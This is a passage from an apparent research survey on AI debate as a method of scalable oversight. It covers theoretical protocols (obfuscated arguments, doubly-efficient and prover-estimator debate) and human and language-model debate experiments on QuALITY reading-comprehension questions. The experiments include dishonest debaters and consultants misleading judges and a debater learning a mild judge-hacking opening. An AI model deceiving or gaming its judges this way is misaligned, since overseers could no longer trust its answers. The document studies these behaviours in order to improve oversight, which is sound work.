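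The prime-counting example fails in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the total but can only estimate the count in each half. When Alice claims seven primes up to 16, Bob knows she is wrong but not in which half. If he guesses at each of the four splits, his chance of reaching 15 is one in 16. With about a million numbers and twenty splits, his chance of reaching a single false prime is about one in a million.

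Barnes and Christiano described the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a fast, randomised checker can verify. This is a far weaker result than the 2018 theorem. They had hoped that a model could use its own concepts to find the faulty part of a huge argument. But an expert often knows an answer through experience and intuition, while the argument that a layperson can follow has a quite different structure, so the expert's knowledge may not help find an error in it.

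One possible response to obfuscated arguments is to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws. Another is to stop trying to verify everything by debate and find other reasons to trust what models have learned from data. The later protocols take the first approach, each restricting arguments in a different way.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al.) restricts the debaters to arguments that someone could write out in full. A task is a procedure of T steps, such as a research plan in plain language. Some steps are mechanical, and others require human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. The debaters predict these judgements, and the judge can ask people for real ones.

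The simplest protocol uses cross-examination and has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step of the procedure.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step, together with the earlier results on which it depends, and checks it.

The honest debater must carry out the procedure, which takes time on the order of T log T, only slightly more than doing the task without convincing anyone. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. If people always give the same judgement on the same question, the theorem guarantees that the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The name refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge.

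An obfuscated argument does not work here because the procedure is fixed before the debate. Alice cannot invent convenient steps, and Bob can run the procedure himself to find the first place where her results differ from his. In an extended version, Alice may propose her own solution, but she must also supply a complete justification that careful people could check step by step.

Human judgement varies from person to person, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each judgement as a probability. In their example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in that study. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

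This protocol requires that small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a procedure K-Lipschitz if changing every judgement's probability by a small amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. Averaging many people's answers easily meets this condition, but checking whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. For procedures that meet the condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

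The number of human judgements is then proportional to K² and still does not depend on T, but it can be very large. With K equal to 1, the judge in the published protocol has to detect an error of about one part in 600 in Alice's probability, and the formula for the sample size gives roughly twenty million judgements to settle one dispute. The theorem is about how the number of judgements scales with task length, and practical use of the protocol would require much smaller constants.

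The more basic limitation is the length of the written argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a piece of software. Under the doubly-efficient rules, the model would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument a person can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. The debaters then have to limit themselves to exploring part of the argument, as in the 2018 proposal, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

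### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to exploring one path through a large argument, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out a simplified version:

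1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or correct.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's estimates for the new subclaims fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains an amount proportional to rᵏ, where k is the round number and r is a constant greater than 2. If she predicted an error and is wrong, she loses the same amount. If she called the estimate correct, she scores zero. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

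This helps with the 100-step argument. Alice knows that her conclusion is false and that one step is wrong, but not which one. Bob can give each step a probability of 99% and the conclusion a probability near zero. These estimates are consistent, because a 1% doubt about each of 100 steps adds up to one expected error. To gain, Alice would have to say which of his estimates are wrong and in which direction. She doesn't know where the error is either, so on average she gains nothing.

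Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, and which takes about as much effort to run as the prover does. They construct the estimator by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so Alice's strategy must be fixed first. The guarantee therefore applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

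An honest Alice can still win if Bob lies. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he can keep his estimates consistent by also giving a wrong probability to at least one subclaim. Alice then pursues that error through successive levels of subclaims. Eventually Bob gives an accurate estimate that contradicts his earlier ones, or the judge rules on the last claim. Alice may have lost points in every earlier round, but the rewards grow fast enough to make up for this. If r is 3, she might lose 3, 9 and 27 points and then win 81.

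### What stability excludes

A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are right and her conclusion is true, but Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion a probability near zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on any single step. The judge may not be able to detect an error that small, so Alice could lose even though her argument is sound.

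For this reason, the guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly affect the truth of the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the conclusion. An argument from three independent pieces of evidence has this property if any two are enough to support the conclusion. If each piece is 90% likely to hold, at least two hold about 97% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof, based on John von Neumann's majority-voting method, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims.

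This condition excludes arguments whose conclusion depends on every step, such as a long proof, unless the judge can detect very small errors. The reward ratio r must be at least one divided by the error that the argument must tolerate. If that error is one percentage point, r must be at least 100, and with r at 100 a single verdict in the fifth round is worth ten billion points. Training a model on rewards that vary so widely would probably be difficult.

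The stability condition also needed correction. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given others). The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim by itself). Three authors who joined the paper later found and fixed the error.

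The protocol rejects the prover's case when no stable argument for a true answer exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because a dishonest prover gains nothing from unstable arguments either. But debate may then fail to support answers that the model can correctly identify as true, so honest debaters could be less capable than Irving and colleagues hoped.

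In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. As she understood the condition in 2025, it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, and the protocol does not solve the examples in *Debate update*. She had always thought the difficulty was telling good long arguments from bad ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not do that. Irving agreed. But Barnes also thought it plausible that her own recipe for obfuscated arguments does not work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments could have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, stable arguments may be more common than those debates suggested.

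The proof also assumes that Bob can access whatever Alice knows. Irving said in the same discussion that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot handle. Another commenter asked what happens if people are systematically biased, for example by rating pleasant claims as more probable. Irving replied that such a bias can defeat the method before the debate protocol is applied, since debate only speeds up an evaluation that must already be sound.

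### How little the judge must read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), count the bits the judge has to read and leave out the debaters' effort. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

To get an upper limit, they describe the calculation as a circuit, a network of logic gates with two inputs each. As before, Alice writes out every step and Bob disputes one, which here is a single gate. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the disputed gate, then three more for Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge therefore reads 23 bits.

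They also prove a lower limit: if the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. This figure is best taken as an order of magnitude, because their upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that does the judge's checking. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 queries.

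Either figure is tiny, which supports the idea that human time need not limit debate. But it does not show whether Bob can find the faulty gate. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the result does not help with obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the number of queries would stay small if the debaters had limited power.

### Proofs and tests

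The OpenAI team tried structured rounds and cross-examination with people, using good-faith replays in place of real copies. The three later results are mathematical, and none of the papers supports its protocol with an experiment on language models. For doubly-efficient debate, the proof assistant Lean has checked a slightly altered version of the main theorem, which confirms the reasoning but not the assumptions about models and people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list testing their query result on language models as an open problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that the biggest empirical question for prover-estimator debate is how to design a training set-up at all, and they suspect that following the rules exactly would be too restrictive.

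Most debate experiments with language models use simpler rules, closer to the free-text debates that the OpenAI team abandoned, though some later ones split claims recursively. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since *Debate update* had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommended training judges well, having them study each debate closely, and requiring them to reach the right answer very reliably. She thought that trying to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin pushes researchers to run many cheap, shallow debates, in which a liar would seldom need an obfuscated argument to win.

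## Human debaters on reading-comprehension questions

The OpenAI team recorded few verdicts and had no comparison group. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University ran three larger experiments that recorded judges' verdicts, included comparison groups, and used questions with known answers. The debaters were people, since language models still argued poorly. Irving and Amanda Askell had already argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that research on how people interact with alignment methods should not wait for machine learning to catch up. Debate helped the judges in only one of the three experiments.

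### The QuALITY questions

All three experiments used QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. Three or five other people read the whole text and answered without a time limit, while five more had 45 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. Pang and colleagues kept a question if most of the untimed readers agreed on the answer and found the question unambiguous. They labelled it hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and about half of the questions were hard by this measure. When new readers answered a sample of the hard questions without a time limit, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time.

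Reading-comprehension questions suit experiments on debates in which the debaters know more than the judge. Debaters who have read the story know things that the judge cannot learn quickly, and researchers can check the judge's verdict against an agreed answer.

However, the judge may not need much of the story. Careful readers thought that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but that only 26.1% needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for language models that reuses 202 of the questions, reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs from the text. A debater may therefore be able to settle the dispute by quoting the right paragraph.

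### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the shortest possible debate, with one independent argument for each side and no replies. For each question, they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. They hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus one to three excerpts from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

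The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story in that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts chosen for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. With the story alone, judges were right on 63% to 70% of questions, depending on the group. Excerpts raised this to between 72% and 74%. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was lower, at 68% to 72%, but the arguments had no clear effect.

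Lack of time does not seem to explain this. In a pilot, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced nearly the same accuracy, and in the main experiment half of the judges who saw arguments answered within 57 seconds. Mistrust may have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled, though they were about as accurate as the others. Parrish and colleagues also suspected that the arguments misled people because nobody pointed out the flaws in them, and suggested that debate might need more than one turn.

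### Adding a rebuttal

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested that suggestion. They kept the original arguments and hired professional writers to rebut them. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot. These judges could again see the story and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments and once more after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the excerpts but no arguments.

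Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because the judges had been too confident.

| Abstain unless | Arguments shown | First judgement: right / wrong | Second judgement: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | no | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| 60% sure | yes | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
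| 75% sure | no | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| 75% sure | yes | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

In every row of the table, judges who read the arguments gave slightly fewer right answers than those who did not, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Adding counter-arguments did not change this.

Poorly written arguments are probably not the cause. Parrish and colleagues rated the arguments on four stories above 7 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant that they could not think of a better argument. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to counter. The researchers partly attribute the result to the questions. Some ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers may then be defensible even though one is better. An honest debater cannot refute the other answer to such a question by pointing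 to a fact.

Even with two turns, the debate was limited. The people who wrote the opening arguments never answered their critics, and the judge could not ask anyone a question.

### A judge who sees only quotations

In the third experiment, Michael and colleagues changed nearly all of this. They recruited 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The debates ran from February to August 2023 and covered hard questions about science-fiction stories. The researchers excluded questions that careful readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story.

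The judge could not open the story, and a debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and two answers, and gives a probability for each.
2. The debaters, each assigned one answer, write their opening statements at the same time.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The debaters reply in turn, and the exchange continues until the judge ends it.

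Each speech had at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software checked against the story. Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe, and confident errors lower their scores sharply. Each debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

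Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to rule against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They instead told judges to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultants had the same evidence as debaters and twice the space per turn, and judges could question them for as long as they liked.

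| | Number judged | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants, and the debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies. Debate accuracy was not far below 92.5%, which the researchers estimated was the best possible result because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked. A judge who put 50% on each answer at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Debate judges scored higher than this on average, but the length penalty and confident mistakes brought the consultancy judges' average below it.

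The evidence for the ten-point gap is modest. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The percentages imply about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and one more correct verdict in consultancy would have raised that 4% to about 7% by the same test. The result remains just inside the usual 5% threshold after allowing for differences between judges. The researchers added consultancy only in June, when the participants had already judged many debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. This may have favoured debate.

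Dan Valentine, who worked on a study of debates between language models, later reported in a forum comment that his team had given the human transcripts to a GPT-4 judge. Like the human judges, GPT-4 was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies, and it agreed with them much more often on the debates. The team did not include these results in its paper.

### How judges went wrong

Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right at that level of confidence. Debate judges had lower calibration error than consultancy judges, but they were still overconfident when most certain. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. This matters if people plan to act only on the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three experiments, said in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial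 Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. He found this somewhat worrying after months of careful work with the students.

Michael and colleagues read every transcript that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what went wrong, often noting more than one problem. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Better debaters and a rule requiring one more round might prevent many of these errors, though a stronger dishonest debater might also cause new ones.

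In consultancy, by contrast, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the wrong verdicts. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Participants learned that a consultant who was asked for evidence on the other side could say that the story contained none. In a debate, the opponent could answer that claim by quoting the evidence.

One of the published transcripts is about a story called "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells weapons to Cuban agents. The question is whether he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans or trouble for the Americans from the Cubans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance near the United States, and after one round the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer. The honest debater then pointed out that Pashkov said this before he betrayed the Cubans,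 and quoted a passage in which he leaves their ammunition invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. Another judge, who heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, got the question wrong. The researchers chose this example to show how an opponent can help, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

Debaters also used fewer quotations per round than consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to support every claim with evidence because the judge has no other reason to believe it, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent does not refute it. If so, the judges were relying on the 2018 argument's central inference, that a capable opponent would have exposed a false claim. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

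### GPT-4 as a debater

When GPT-4 argued in place of people, with the same human judges, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated text. Judges also rated it lower for engaging with its opponent's arguments, at 1.6 out of 5 compared with 2.5 for people.

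GPT-4 was even worse at lying as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Participants noticed that they could often tell it was lying by asking it to summarize the story or questioning it about the other answer. GPT-4 was therefore far from the worst case that consultancy is meant to represent.

Michael and colleagues infer that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When people argue instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change is statistically significant, and GPT-4 differs from a student debater in more than skill. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may make it worse at lying than its general ability would suggest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs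 Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives the inference some support from other models. Human judges who could not read the stories in question were wrong in 12% of the models' debates and 22% of their consultancies.

### Why the results differ

| | Single-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only, no time limit |
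| Exchange | One independent argument per side | Argument and counter-argument | As many rounds as the judge wants |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters, with months of practice |
| Judges | Crowdworkers | Freelancers selected in a pilot | The same people as the debaters |
| Baseline | Story, with or without excerpts | Story with excerpts | Consultancy |
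| Effect of debate | None clear | None clear | 10 points higher |

The change of baseline may matter most. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed advisers are better than one who may be lying. Debate could be better than a single adviser even if its arguments add nothing to the excerpts. In the single-turn experiment, excerpts made judges more accurate, but the accompanying arguments did not. In the later experiment, judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates (5.8% against 3.5%), but they often lacked the key passage because a dishonest consultant had left it out. Both results would make sense if judges benefit mainly from evidence picked by two people with opposite aims.

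Michael and colleagues could have tested this by giving another group of judges only the quotations from both debaters. Without that group, it is unclear how much the arguments contributed to the 84%. The transcript about Pashkov suggests that explanation helped, since the judge changed sides only after a debater explained how the quotations fitted together.

Michael and colleagues emphasise other differences. They suspect that the earlier judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn more by skimming the story. A judge who cannot open the story has to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues also think that open-ended debates discourage lying, because a debater never knows whether the opponent will get another chance to reply. The writers in the earlier experiments did not risk a later rebuttal.

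The number of turns alone is a weaker explanation. A second turn made no difference in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where language models debated about a story hidden from the judges, judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. The judges in these comparisons could not ask questions or decide when to stop, so either ability could still have helped.

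Practice may have mattered as well. The students met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and as judges they knew from experience how a dishonest debater works. The questions had also changed, so accuracy figures from the different experiments are not directly comparable.

Because all these features changed together, the three experiments cannot show which one made the difference. To find out, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by giving the students' judges five minutes with the story or by not letting those judges ask questions. That would be slow with people, since the third experiment alone took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

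The positive result also comes from an easier setting than the one in which the OpenAI team encountered obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters could quote a text that both sides accepted, whereas the physics debaters had no such text. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a dishonest strategy that could defeat debate but that their students did not discover. Longer debates on these stories would do little to reveal one. As Bowman pointed out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, debaters quote more of the story in every round, so a judge who lets them continue long enough can ignore the arguments and read the story.

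## Language models debating a text the judge cannot see

When GPT-4 replaced the student debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Two other studies from the same period also hid the text from the judge, but used language models for all of the debating and most of the judging. Models can hold thousands of debates on the same questions, so researchers could vary the debaters' skill and measure the effect on the judge's accuracy. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the results may not apply to later ones.

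### One statement per side

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier attempts there, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan limited each side to one statement. Two copies of Claude 2 read a QuALITY passage, and each argued for one of two answers without seeing the other's argument. They could only guess what the opponent might say and try to answer it in advance. Software checked their quotations against the passage, and the judge, also a version of Claude 2, was told to trust only quotations that matched.

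The experiments follow an agenda drafted for Anthropic and New York University, which deliberately departs from the 2018 proposal. The debate has "no explicit tree structure", and the judge reads the whole debate instead of ruling on a single point of dispute. The experiments therefore leave out the narrowing that makes the prime-counting example work. The drafters expected this change to make debate less brittle, but they also expected that some questions would take a huge amount of work to settle and that others would perhaps be impossible.

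Radhakrishnan made the debaters more persuasive in two ways. The first was best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The debater wrote N arguments, the judge rated each one with a stock sentence in place of the opponent's argument, and the debate used the one that made the judge most confident in the debater's answer. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the model. The same model wrote both arguments, and its reward for each was the judge's score for that argument's answer minus the judge's score for the other answer.

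Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on 1,586 questions with known answers. For comparison, he trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 new questions, with the first column averaged over debaters of different strengths.

| Training steps | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
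| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge's 67% accuracy is well above chance, so the wording of the questions and answers must contain clues to the correct answer. The arguments raised accuracy by about six points before the judge had any training and by almost eleven afterwards. Radhakrishnan did not test consultancy, or a judge who saw only the quotations, so the gain may come from the quoted evidence and not from the arguments around it.

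Both methods made the debaters win more often, and combining them worked better than either alone. But when two equally strong debaters debated each other, their skill had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the most likely reason was the models' limited ability. When the debaters were unequal, accuracy depended heavily on which one had the right answer, though less so with the trained judge.

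In early runs, before judge training began, the debater also learned to open its case for the wrong answer by granting that the other answer might look correct at first glance, and the judge favored cases that opened this way. This mild form of judge hacking stopped being a problem once the judge trained alongside the debater, but that training needs correct answers. Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge on questions with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new kind of task. This would test whether good judging transfers, but these experiments did not reach that stage.

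### Three rounds with checked quotations

Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. They used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories and kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. In each debate, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

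Each debate had three rounds, in which the two debaters planned in private scratchpads and then wrote up to 150 words each at the same time. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so that judges read about as much in a consultation as in a debate. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

The debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral, an open model. Most of these also served as judges. Model judges favoured longer arguments, and their verdicts could change when the two answers swapped places. The researchers therefore enforced the word limits and ran every judgement with the answers in both orders.

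Khan and colleagues used best-of-N, in which the debater writes several arguments and GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge cannot see the story, picks the most persuasive. They also tried critique-and-refinement. In this method, another model reads the story and criticises the debater's draft, GPT-4-Turbo picks the most helpful criticism, and the debater rewrites the draft. Both methods made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

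### Accuracy with model and human judges

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, and each argument was the best of 16. The model judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Direct answering, with the story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from the readers who tested QuALITY, and Khan and colleagues expect people to do at least as well on the clearer questions they selected. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy without the story and its accuracy with it, while weaker judge models gained less.

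The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers chose the judges for the quality of their explanations and how often they agreed with one another. They didn't select for accuracy because that would have meant using the correct answers in the method. The figure for direct answering comes from a different set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. However, accuracy was between 86% and 92% in debates between GPT-4 models on several other batches of questions, so easy questions probably don't explain much of the gain.

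Accuracy in debate was identical for people who judged a finished transcript and people who could comment and ask questions after each round. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. It also weakens the explanation that the student debates at New York University succeeded because judges could ask questions, although models may respond to questions less usefully than people do.

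Human judges tended to be underconfident after debates, whereas the judges of the student debates had been overconfident when most certain. Model judges were also overconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judges' verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Combining six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as high as 98%.

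### Rating the debaters

In this study, a debater's persuasiveness is how often the judge chooses its answer, right or wrong. Measuring it requires no answer key, so developers could in principle train for it on questions that nobody can answer. Each debater argued both sides of every question because some answers are easier to defend than others.

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament, made from four models with different amounts of best-of-N and critique-and-refinement. Each debater played four opponents of similar rank on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system designed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected share of wins for debater 1 is

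1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of their debates against each other, and a debater with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, averaged over the judge models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. This difference implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates.

Each debater then received two more ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings for defending right answers, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Each debater also argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judges were more accurate when the debater was more persuasive. The trend held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, even though GPT-4-Turbo had picked the arguments.

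### How better liars can leave the judge better informed

Judges do better with debaters who are also better at defending false answers, which may seem odd. Suppose each debater has one strength for right answers and another for wrong answers, and a side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of both sides. This is the Elo formula written with strengths instead of ratings, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The numbers below are invented.

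| | Strength when right | Strength when wrong | Beats weak model when right | Beats weak model when wrong | Judge accuracy against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 3 | 2 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Strong model A | 12 | 4 | 86% | 57% | 75% |
| Strong model B | 6 | 8 | 75% | 73% | 43% |

Model A is twice as strong as the weak model at arguing for the wrong answer and four times as strong at arguing for the right one. It wins most debates against the weak model even when it is wrong. But in a debate between two copies of A, the right side has strength 12 and the wrong side 4, so the judge is right 75% of the time, up from 60% with two copies of the weak model.

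Model B also wins more than the weak model on both sides, but most of its improvement is in defending wrong answers. When it defends them, judges are right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. B's overall win rate against the weak model is 74%, slightly higher than A's 71%, so a developer who looked only at wins would prefer B.

More persuasive debaters therefore don't necessarily make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters resembled A. They take this as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying in debates about these stories, which is the central claim of the 2018 proposal. They call it only weak evidence about optimal play, because their debaters were far from optimal. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

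The same methods that raised accuracy in debate lowered it in consultancy. With no opponent to reply, consultants with the wrong answer improved more than those with the right one as both became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers from earlier training, and that best-of-N let them find deceptive approaches. Since the models and the selection method were the same in both cases, the contrast is good evidence that having an opponent matters.

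Results from human judges give some support to the idea that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. The human judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo than when they were GPT-4-Turbo. But accuracy was about the same for the two weaker models, even though their persuasiveness ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from model judges, and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

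### What the quotations contribute

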